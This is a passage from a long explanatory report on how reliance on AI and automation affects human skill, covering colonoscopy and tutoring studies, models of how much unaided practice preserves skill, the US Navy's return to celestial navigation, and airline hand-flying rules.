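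In both studies, doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI because the research design required it. Few hospitals would choose this once they trusted the software. No colonoscopy study has yet measured how doctors perform after several years of using AI on every patient, which is the situation that matters most for reversal.

### Learning with AI from the start

All of these doctors could do the work before the software arrived. Two randomised experiments tested people who were still learning.

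*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups for four sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the year's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam with no help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and teachers supplied it with the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

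Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent better than the book group on the practice problems, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, the plain chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had AI. Many students had used the plain chatbot to get answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm, but the guarded tutor group still did only about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI. A school that looked only at practice results would have wrongly concluded that both tools improved learning.

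Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but not a particular library for running several operations at once. All used the library to complete short coding tasks, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

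Scores varied widely with how programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write the code or fix their errors tended to score below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or who asked follow-up questions about code it had written until they understood it, scored 65 per cent or more. These groups were small and the programmers chose their own approach, so those keener to learn may simply have asked better questions.

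Both experiments tested people within the same session or soon after. They show that AI can reduce what a person learns from an hour of practice, but not whether the gap closes as learners gain experience. Some evidence also points the other way. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), who reported that using computer-aided detection in initial endoscopy training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The software may help because it marks where to look on the screen, much as a teacher would, while trainees still have to handle the camera and judge the growth. A student has much less to do when a chatbot writes out a full solution.

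### Why never-skilling is a different problem

People usually relearn a decayed skill faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of syllables in the 1880s and tested himself at intervals, found that relearning a list took less time than learning it the first time, even when he could recall little of it. A radiologist whose skill has faded can therefore benefit from a refresher course or a few weeks of reading scans unaided, whereas one who never acquired the skill has to learn it from the beginning.

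An organisation can let an experienced person's skill slip and restore it before the tool is expected to be withdrawn, but with learners it has to act during training. It can do this by deciding which parts of the work they do before they get the tool, or by choosing a tool that gives them hints.

Never-skilling can also lower a department's capacity when no individual gets any worse. Suppose the 60 readers on duty in the previous section's hospital network have all kept 90 per cent of their skill, which gives a fallback capacity ratio of 1.35. Each year six of them retire, and their replacements, who trained with AI, can do only 40 per cent of a fully skilled reader's work without it. After five years half of the readers are new. Even if the others have lost no more skill, the average is 65 per cent and the ratio is just under 1, so some urgent scans would go unread in an outage.

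The colonoscopy studies could not have detected a change like this, because Budzyń and colleagues counted only doctors who worked in both periods, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices.

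## How much unaided practice would hold a skill steady?

In both colonoscopy studies the doctors did about half of their examinations without AI, but the doctors in Poland got worse while those in Japan did not. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so a hospital that wants to keep its staff's skill has to rely on theory to choose an engagement share, the fraction of cases that people work through themselves although the AI could do them. Two preprints give very different figures. Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI would preserve most skill. Bauer (2026) calculates in *The Institutional Window* that radiologists would have to work through 92 per cent of cases themselves to hold their skill constant, and software developers 75 per cent.

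### Practice against forgetting

Park and colleagues, who are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, treat skill as a balance between learning and forgetting. H is a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks delegated to the AI, so the engagement share is 1 − D. Skill changes over time at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

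The first part is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster when they have more skill to build on, but they slow down as they approach mastery. The small constant ε (0.01) lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, at a speed set by β. People forget faster when they delegate a larger share of tasks and when they have more skill to lose.

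Skill stops changing when the two parts are equal. Ignoring ε and dividing both sides by H gives α(1 − H)(1 − D) = βD, and therefore a steady level of

H* = 1 − βD / [α(1 − D)]

The steady level of skill falls to zero when α(1 − D) = βD, or D = α/(α + β). If people delegate more than that, their remaining practice cannot offset forgetting at any level of skill.

Park and colleagues estimated the two rates by fitting the equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They got α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With those values, someone who delegates half the work settles at a skill of 0.69, and skill falls to zero at D = 0.76. The minimum engagement share is about 24 per cent, but that only keeps skill above zero. Rearranging the formula gives the share needed to hold skill at any level H, β/[α(1 − H) + β]. The table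 gives this share for the school-test rates and for the faster rates that Park and colleagues use in their simulations (α = 0.05, β = 0.03).

| Skill to be held | Engagement share, school-test rates | Engagement share, simulation rates |
|---|---|---|
| Just above zero | 24% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 86% |

The hospital network in the earlier example could cover its urgent scans as long as its 60 readers kept about two thirds of their skill. If this equation applied to radiology, they would need to read roughly half to two thirds of their scans unaided to keep that much. A 20 per cent share is too low for any row of the table.

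### The 20 per cent rule

The claim about 20 per cent comes from a simulation with an additional equation for delegation. The simulated people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. Park and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 people for 200 time steps. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They conclude that beyond a critical threshold near 0.85, a slightly better AI causes human skill to collapse.

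Park and colleagues then tested mandatory practice at K = 0.90. Without it, skill ended at 0.159. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised this to 0.305, which is the source of the paper's statement that the policy "preserves 92% more capability". That 92 per cent is a gain over a very low baseline and is unrelated to Bauer's 92 per cent of cases. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8, so even with 20 per cent practice they lost more than 60 per cent of it. Skill ended above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, only when mandatory practice reached 40 per cent.

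The threshold depends heavily on where the simulation starts. When Park and colleagues solved their equations for people who begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of their work, skill stayed close to 1 for every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore applies to people who start with a skill of 0.8, already delegate a tenth of their work and are subject to random shocks. Such people might exist, but the threshold isn't a property of AI itself.

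To relate K to real systems, Park and colleagues divided an AI's score by an expert's on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and averaged the four ratios. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.86, so GPT-4 was already past the threshold when it came out in March 2023. A more sceptical estimate of its bar exam result lowers its score to 0.83. Every later AI system they list scores 0.94 or above. Exam scores are a poor guide to how much work people hand over to AI, and their model does not tie its time steps to months or years, so one cannot tell whether the collapse is overdue. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

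Their most alarming claim is that recovery from a decade of full delegation would take centuries of AI-free practice. Their supplement estimates that someone starting from zero skill, without AI, would need about 2,000 time units to reach a skill of 0.5. That estimate seems to ignore the way learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation with the same rates gives about 92 units, and their sensitivity analysis reports 78. Under full delegation, skill would take about 69 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, so in this model recovery takes roughly as long as the loss, which is slow but doesn't make delegation irreversible.

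### When only failures teach

Bauer's formula comes from Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, who model how much a firm should involve its workers when an AI usually does the job better. Bauer applies it in a paper that is mainly about whether liability clauses can show clients that a firm has kept its skills. Let A be the AI's ability, π the probability that it fails, and e the engagement share. In each period a worker's skill changes by

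(A − H)(1 − π)[φπe − γ(1 − e)]

The square brackets hold the balance between learning, at rate φ, and erosion, at rate γ. Erosion comes from the cases left to the AI. Learning comes from the cases in which the worker is engaged, but the formula multiplies these by π, so they teach only in proportion to how often the AI fails. Singh and colleagues reason that a worker learns best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, because a system that always works offers no practice in taking over. Skill holds steady when φπe = γ(1 − e), which gives

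e = γ / (φπ + γ)

For radiology, Bauer sets φ at 0.40, γ at 0.45 and π at 0.10, and the formula gives 0.92. To hold her skill steady, a radiologist therefore has to work through 918 of every 1,000 scans. The AI fails on about 92 of those, which produces 37 units of learning (92 × 0.40). This offsets the 37 units of erosion from the 82 scans she leaves to the AI (82 × 0.45). For software development, Bauer sets φ at 0.60, γ at 0.55 and π at 0.30, which gives 0.75. The result is also about 0.75 for legal research and audit, and 0.81 for social work.

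In this model, people need more unaided practice when the AI is more reliable, because their ordinary work then gives them fewer instructive cases. If the radiology system failed on 5 per cent of scans instead of 10, the share of scans that staff must read unaided would rise from 92 to 96 per cent. At a 1 per cent failure rate it would be 99 per cent, and the hospital could leave only one scan in a hundred to the system. Singh and colleagues connect this to Bainbridge's irony that successful automation removes the practice operators need. Park and colleagues find something similar, in that their simulated people kept 2.7 times as much skill when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never failed.

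Under this formula, skill holds steady only at exactly the required share of practice. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which uses the same equation, shows that skill climbs to the AI's level above that share and sinks to a floor below it. Park and colleagues' equation instead gives a stable level for each amount of practice, which seems closer to how people behave. Singh and colleagues' version also implies that a sufficiently engaged worker would eventually match any AI, and they assume that a worker who is already as good as the AI loses nothing through disuse. These assumptions suit their study of workers who are somewhat worse than the AI, but they make the model a doubtful guide for an expert who is better than her software.

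### Where the gap comes from

When both thresholds are written as engagement shares, Park and colleagues' β/(α + β) has the same form as Bauer's γ/(φπ + γ), but without π. The π appears because a person in Bauer's model learns only from cases in which the AI fails, whereas in Park and colleagues' model she learns from every case she works through. The table applies both assumptions to each set of rates, with an AI that fails one time in ten.

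| Rates used | Only AI failures teach | All practice teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Bauer, radiology | 92% | 53% |
| Park and colleagues, simulation | 86% | 38% |
| Park and colleagues, school tests | 75% | 24% |

Changing the assumption about what people learn from moves the required share by 39 to 51 percentage points. Changing the rates moves it by 17 points in one column and 29 in the other. What people learn from therefore matters more than the rates, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the required share and 20 per cent. Even if all practice taught, Bauer's radiologists would have to work through more than half of their cases unaided. The rest of the gap arises because 20 per cent would not hold skill steady even in Park and colleagues' own equation.

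Bauer considers a middle position, in which checking a correct AI output also builds skill, but only a fraction κ as much as dealing with a failure. The required share becomes γ/[φ(κ + π(1 − κ)) + γ]. If κ is one half, the radiology figure drops from 92 to 67 per cent, and making the AI ten times more reliable raises it only to 69 per cent. At κ = 1, the share is 53 per cent regardless of reliability.

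He argues that κ is close to zero, citing the mammography experiment described earlier, in which inexperienced readers classified 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. But that experiment measured how bad advice affects a reader's immediate answer, not what she learns from checking. In the Anthropic study, programmers who questioned the assistant's code seemed to learn more, so κ may depend on how carefully people check.

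The assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures is least plausible for unaided work. Singh and colleagues count reviewing and verifying the AI's output as engagement, and a reviewer who approves a stream of correct answers may well learn little. Bauer, however, concludes that radiologists should read more than nine cases in ten "without decisive machine input". A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's markings searches the whole image whether or not the AI is right, so the AI's failure rate should make little difference to that practice. The failure rate could still matter through feedback, because radiologists often never find out whether a reading was correct, and a disagreement with the AI may prompt someone to check. Where feedback is that scarce, failures could be unusually valuable cases, though people probably learn from other cases too.

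### How good are the numbers?

Most of the rates in both papers are based on little evidence. Besides the school tests, Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates for four other fields, each from one measured decline. They acknowledge that a single point can always be fitted exactly. They also set the learning rate for these fields at 1 by convention instead of estimating it, so the four cases cannot be used to estimate how much practice is enough.

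Several of the declines used in the model also don't measure how much skill people lost. In aviation, 38 per cent of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator study, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 per cent loss of average skill, but the two can differ a lot. If pilots score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 80, about 2 per cent fail. If the average drops to 83, a fall of only 17 per cent, then 38 per cent fail. For navigation, they turned a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30 per cent. The 17 per cent gap among the Turkish students is the difference between two groups learning new material, so it shows that one group learned less, not that it forgot anything.

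Only the school-test fit estimates learning and forgetting together, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for the share of mathematics that pupils delegate. Adoption in Sweden reached 97 per cent in 2022, far beyond the collapse point of 76 per cent, so the fitted equation implies that Swedish teenagers will eventually lose nearly all their mathematical skill. Curriculum changes, the pandemic and many other things also affected the scores, and Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish a cause. The learning rate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.008 to 0.038. With β held at 0.004, the minimum engagement share ranges from about 10 to 33 per cent across that interval.

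Bauer describes his values as orders of magnitude rather than measurements. His erosion rate for radiology comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, which covers a different specialty, and he notes that its causal interpretation is disputed. His erosion rate for software comes from payroll data showing fewer jobs for young developers, but these data do not measure how fast skills fade. He gives no source for the learning rates. He shows that raising or lowering the erosion rate by half leaves the radiology share between 85 and 94 per cent, but the two rates affect the share only through their ratio, so an unsupported learning rate undermines the result just as much. The 30 per cent failure rate for software comes from studies published in 2022 and 2023 that counted security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. If current tools fail on 5 per cent of tasks, his formula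 gives a share of 95 per cent for software.

The Japanese colonoscopy results are hard to reconcile with Bauer's version. At his rates for radiology, doctors who did only half of their examinations unaided should have lost skill steadily. The comparison is loose, because a doctor using the AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen, and so hands over only part of the job. The results fit better with the idea that doctors learn from ordinary practice.

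Neither preprint reports a tested result. Bauer also declares a commercial interest. He runs a compliance and strategy consultancy and has published a practitioner book that draws on this work. A high required share of unaided practice would presumably make such advice more valuable, though anyone can check his equations.

### Measuring the share directly

An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would recruit practitioners who already have the skill, test them before they get the AI, and randomly assign them to work unaided on 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of cases for at least a year. Everyone would take the same kind of test without AI every three months, on cases whose correct answers are known. The required share would be the smallest one at which people score as well as the group that never uses AI, a comparison that both colonoscopy studies lacked.

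Testing on a fixed set of cases would take much less work than tracking results in patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of picking up a fall in adenoma detection as large as the Polish one, a study needs about 820 examinations in each group, before allowing for differences between doctors. To pick up a fall half that size, it needs about 3,400.

To tell the two theories apart, the researchers would also vary how often the AI fails and whether participants read cases unaided or check the AI's output. They would use archived cases so that no patient is at risk. If Bauer is right, people working with an AI that fails on 2 per cent of cases should lose skill faster than those whose AI fails on 10 per cent, even if both groups work through the same number of cases. If people learn from all practice, the failure rate should hardly matter. The group that only checks output would also provide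 a direct estimate of κ, which Bauer calls the most valuable parameter to estimate directly.

At the end, the researchers would take the AI away from everyone and keep testing for several months. How quickly scores recovered would show whether people had lost skill or only attention, and whether skill returns more slowly than it is lost, as Park and colleagues predict.

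## What did the US Navy restore when it brought back celestial navigation?

That experiment is still only a proposal, but the US Navy has done a cruder version of it. Over about a decade, the Navy stopped teaching its people celestial navigation (finding their position by the sun and stars), and then tried to get the skill back.

Celestial navigation requires a sextant, an accurate clock and a printed almanac. The sextant, a hand-held instrument, measures a star's angle above the horizon, and the almanac gives the spot on Earth directly beneath the star at the moment of the measurement. At that spot the star would be straight overhead, and each degree lower it appears puts the ship 60 nautical miles further away. A star at 50 degrees is 40 degrees short of overhead, so the ship lies somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from the spot. A second star gives a second circle, which crosses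 the first at two points. These are usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is hers, and a third star checks the result. She does the trigonometry, a step called sight reduction, with tables or software. A sextant error of a sixtieth of a degree shifts the circle by one nautical mile, and a clock that is four seconds wrong can shift the position by about as much.

A skilled celestial navigator may get within 1.5 miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within feet, according to Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the US Naval Academy (Associated Press, *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*). His colleague Alex Reardon thought even a skilled navigator might be off by several miles (HeraldNet, *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*).

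### When the teaching stopped and restarted

By 1995 GPS could locate a ship almost anywhere. The next year the Naval Academy began reviewing its curriculum, and the reviewers decided that the required course on star navigation was outdated. Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, gave another reason in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, the Navy's electronic chart, and "we don't have infinite training time available".

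Accounts differ on whether the teaching ended in 1998, 2000 or 2006, because the Navy dropped it at different times for different people. The dates below come mainly from the Academy's announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), and from what Navy spokeswoman Katherine Meadows told the Associated Press and the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. Quartermasters are enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation.

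| Who | Teaching stopped | Teaching resumed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Academy students (midshipmen) | Separate course in 1998, remaining lessons in 2006 | 2015 | Three hours of theory |
| Reserve officer students at universities | 2000 | 2015, at three pilot units | A short survey course |
| Ships' navigators | 2006 | 2011 | 26 hours, with sextant practice |
| Quartermasters | 2006 | Planned for 2016 | Advanced training, with the sextant |

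Newspapers also exaggerated the 1998 cut. According to Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*, the Academy had announced that it would replace pencil-and-paper sight reduction with software and keep teaching the sextant. The Baltimore Sun misread the statement, and the Associated Press and a New York Times editorial repeated the mistake. Some lessons continued for a few years. The Navy also still trained ships' navigators in celestial navigation. In 2004 Rogers spent two weeks studying stars at Norfolk before he joined a cruiser, where he never needed a sextant.

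The plan for quartermasters seems to have been delayed by a year. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) dates the return of basic lessons for new quartermasters and junior officers to 2017.

### What the students learned

The Academy's three hours consisted of slides, homework and tests within a larger navigation course. A spokeswoman, Judy Campbell, told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen "do not learn to use the sextant". In August 2017 an article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, still described the teaching as a brief three-hour introduction. Peter Hogan, one of the midshipmen, thought that learning to use a sextant at sea could fill a whole year of classes. Nearly 600 students a year got more exposure by spending part of the summer on training craft, and Arneson wrote that they came back with a practical understanding of the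 benefits of celestial navigation and of what a day's navigation involves.

That is familiarity, which means an officer knows how the method works and when a ship might need it. Proficiency means an officer can take sights and work out a position to within a mile or two, without help, whenever the sky allows. A ship has an operational fallback if the people on board can rely on the method for as long as its electronics are out while keeping up the ship's other work. Familiarity probably makes an officer quicker to train later, but it isn't enough to navigate a ship across an ocean.

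Whether familiarity was enough depends on what the Navy wanted. Most reports attributed the change to fear of cyberattacks, and Reardon gave his class that reason among others. But Meadows said this fear did not influence the Academy's decision. White said he wanted officers to understand the fundamentals, much as drivers should know roughly where they are going before they follow a car's navigation system. Three hours of theory might help with White's aim, but it does almost nothing to replace GPS.

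The grounding of the minesweeper USS Guardian in 2013 illustrates White's concern. A digital chart showed a Philippine reef in the wrong place, and the crew relied on GPS and failed to heed lighthouses. Star sights would not have saved the ship, because its GPS position was already correct. The crew needed the habit of checking the screen against what they could see.

The Navy trains for proficiency at its school in Newport, Rhode Island, where future ship navigators practise with sextants and plot their own positions. The Navy lengthened the whole navigator course from four weeks to five in February 2015, and by 2026 it lasted seven, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). An instructor credited the longer course with a 17 per cent rise in the graduation and pass rate among enlisted students. That figure covers only results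 at the school, and students still have to maintain the skill at sea.

Many ships apparently give them little chance to do so. Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course, asked more than 1,000 of its students whether they had done one. Fewer than half had, and most admitted that celestial navigation was the first part of their job they sacrificed to administrative duties. The poll was informal, and O'Donnell wants navigators to practice more, but if ships had been following the rule, few future navigators would have answered no. Coast Guard policy likewise required crews of its largest ships to stay proficient, yet according to the 2017 *Proceedings* article, watch officers paid less attention to most sextants than the people taking annual inventories did.

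### Crossing an ocean without GPS

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, with about 3,000 people on board, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego, navigating by sextant, paper chart and hand calculation. O'Donnell joined the ship for the voyage, and Caroline Stanton (later Chlaupek) was its navigator. On the first day the ship ended up 5 nautical miles off its planned track. It stayed within 2 for the rest of the voyage, and by San Diego the team was consistently plotting within 1.

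The hardest part was the long wait between fixes. A navigator needs to see both the star and the horizon, so the team routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and cloud twice stretched the gap beyond 15 hours. At 15 knots, about its average speed, the ship would have covered 225 nautical miles in 15 hours by dead reckoning (estimating position from course, speed and time). Steering one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots puts a ship more than three miles off track, and the navigator learns of it only at the next fix.

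The crossing took a great deal of skilled labour. O'Donnell and Chlaupek report that they both had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and that the calculations alone took three to four hours. Stanton had been training her team since April 2021, according to *Stars Guide Essex Home* (2022), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS. On two earlier ocean crossings, her watch officers and quartermasters had kept practice plots and compared them with GPS. During the voyage itself, sailors elsewhere on the ship followed its position by GPS, with orders to intervene if it strayed 10 nautical miles from its track, but they never had to.

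The Essex therefore had an operational fallback for several days, in open ocean and after months of preparation. The voyage is much weaker evidence that an ordinary ship could cope if it lost GPS without warning and had no instructor from Newport on board. O'Donnell and Chlaupek believe that any graduate of the navigator course could manage with paper charts and STELLA, a Navy program that does the sight reduction on a computer. This method seems the more realistic fallback if an enemy jams GPS while the ship's own computers still work. A power failure is harder to handle. Reardon once served on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and he found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation.

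The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023. On the minesweeper USS Patriot, the bridge team navigated by the stars while colleagues tracked the ship by GPS as a backup, according to DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)*. The commander of the Navy's surface forces now requires every ship on an open-ocean transit to practise the method, as DVIDS's *Steering the Fleet* reported in July 2026. But crews widely neglected the older, stricter daily rule, so the new order is not good evidence of how many practise.

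### Map and compass in the Army

The US Army's nearest equivalent is land navigation, finding the way by map and terrain. *It's in the stars for marine operations instructors, students* (Bridgwater, 2011) described it as a requirement in the leadership schools that soldiers attend as they rise in rank. Soldiers can practise it on almost any training ground, whereas sailors need open water, a clear horizon and a captain willing to take the risk, so an army should find it easier to keep its people proficient.

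Even so, proficient soldiers alone do not give an army a working fallback. According to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a British parliamentary committee that troops would always be prepared to fight without satellites. But when asked whether soldiers with maps and compasses would be efficient and effective, he answered "No, is the simple answer", because 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. Warships have the same limitation. The Essex's navigators replaced GPS as a source of position, but armed forces also use GPS to synchronise their operations, which a sextant cannot do.

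### Who kept the skill alive

The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped. Its students still had to learn the subject because the Coast Guard licence exam emphasised it heavily. One of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its lessons. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, although people had asked for them in 1998 for museums and yachts.

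Some knowledge of celestial navigation survived on board ship. In DVIDS's *Navigating by the Stars*, Matthew Searer, a senior quartermaster on the aircraft carrier USS John C. Stennis, recalled that a chief on the Guardian taught him the basics years before that ship ran aground. Sailors learn this way only if they happen to serve under someone who knows the method and wants to teach it.

An attempt to keep a reserve of experts failed. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation to keep in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation if a national emergency forced the government to shut GPS down. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, he told the Associated Press, "The old celestial navigators all passed away". A school with a compulsory exam avoids this problem by producing new experts every year.

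That exam may eventually drop celestial navigation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is revising the convention that sets minimum training standards for seafarers worldwide. The IMO's *Comprehensive Review of the 1978 STCW Convention and Code* (2025) includes in its list of gaps a call to modernise the requirements for celestial navigation and a proposal to delete every reference to celestial navigation and the sextant. *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* (2026), published by the ship-classification society DNV after the IMO's February session, lists how much of this training seafarers still need among the questions under discussion. The IMO plans to have draft amendments by spring 2027, and Nautilus Federation's *Tales from the international training review* quotes an expectation that the changes will arrive together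 in 2029 or 2030.

GPS has become less dependable at sea. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026). On 1 October the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, landmarks and the stars. Much of the jamming happens in the Gulf, where a sextant is little help. The shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz are two miles wide, and even a good star fix can be off by 1.5 miles. Crews there need radar and landmarks, and celestial navigation is useful mainly in mid-ocean.

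If the IMO deletes its celestial navigation requirement, the US Coast Guard could still keep the subject in its own exam. If the Coast Guard dropped it too, civilian academies would lose a strong reason to teach it, and the Navy might have nobody to relearn it from if it let the skill lapse again.

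## Does flying by hand keep pilots able to do it?

Airlines, unlike the Navy with its sextants, never stopped teaching the manual skill. But qualified pilots typically fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually the take-off and landing, so they seldom use it. If the automation fails in between, they may have to take over within seconds, whereas a ship's navigator who loses GPS in mid-ocean has hours to switch to a sextant.

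US airline pilots can practise flying by hand in simulators, where federal rules require it for certain exercises, and on ordinary flights, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages it but does not require it.

### What the rules require

The main rule is section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*. Before any flight, an airline pilot must have practised slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, and flight without a reliable airspeed reading, all under manual control, within the previous 24 months. In the same period, the pilot must also have practised recovering from a full stall, in which the wings lose lift, and from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or banked far beyond normal. Pilots must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. All of this must be done in one of the two highest grades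 of simulator, but an airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask the FAA to approve another method for up to a year at a time.

The FAA adopted the rule in 2013, and the recurrent training came later. Pilots who were already qualified on 12 March 2019 had a further 12 months to complete it (*14 CFR Ch. I*, 2024). The same exercises are also part of the training for new airline pilots and for those changing aircraft type, under section 121.424 (*Pilots*, eCFR).

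Other training rules add a take-off with a simulated engine failure and a hand-flown approach with the same simulated failure. Pilots fly that approach using the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides an aircraft to the runway along two radio beams, the localiser for left and right and the glide slope for height. Section 121.423 itself does not require pilots to switch off the autopilot on a real flight.

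### What the FAA encourages

The FAA has tried to fill that gap with advice. A January 2013 safety alert encouraged airlines to include hand flying in training and on ordinary flights, according to *Recommendation 16-9*, which the FAA's advisory committee on airline training adopted in 2016. Another alert, "Manual Flight Operations Proficiency", followed in 2017. The fullest advice is Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022). The FAA states that the circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law", so an airline may meet the underlying training rules in some other way.

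Hand flying can mean several things, because three separate systems share the work of flying. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director works out which way to steer and shows the pilot on a display. The FAA wants pilots to practise with different combinations of these systems and gives five examples.

| Autopilot | Autothrottle | Flight director | What the pilot does |
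|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | On | Steers by following the flight director |
| Off | Off | On | Steers by following the flight director and sets power |
| Off | On | Off | Works out the steering from the instruments |
| Off | Off | Off | Works out the steering and sets power |
| On | Off | On | Sets power only |

Pilots call flying without the flight director "raw data" because they have to interpret the instruments themselves. The FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The advisory committee had wanted practice to go beyond the first 1,000 feet after take-off and the last 1,000 before landing. Captains should decide case by case, weighing weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft. Pilots on long flights with extra crew may seldom sit at the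 controls for a landing, so the FAA also wants airlines to make sure they get regular time there.

The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated evidence supports them. The FAA's committee said in 2016 that it knew of no evidence for any particular target, so airlines have no better basis than hospitals for choosing an engagement share.

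None of the five combinations requires a pilot to switch off the moving map or the computer that stores the route. The FAA says a pilot flying on raw data may have to do without these aids, but a pilot could practise all five for years and never have to work out where the aircraft is.

### What sixteen pilots could still do

An experiment at NASA shows why that omission matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying. They flew into Memphis, an airport unfamiliar to most of them, with a co-pilot who carried out instructions but volunteered no help.

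To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a route stored in the flight management computer, which draws the map and tracks progress along the route. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The table gives the share of assigned courses, heights and speeds on which they made a significant error. A significant error was more than 10 knots for speed and more than 300 feet for height.

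| Error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: height | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: localiser | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide slope | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
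| Missed approach: height | not tested | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues concluded that instrument scanning and hand control were largely intact, with some rustiness. Only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practised with all three systems off, so these skills had lasted with little upkeep. Most of the paper's table fits this conclusion, but the results for the missed approach, the last stage of the flight, do not. Pilots on raw data missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in that stage, against 2 of 32 with the flight director. (These figures follow the table; the paper's text reverses the two conditions.) The differences on arrival were not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots the experiment could have failed to detect moderate ones.

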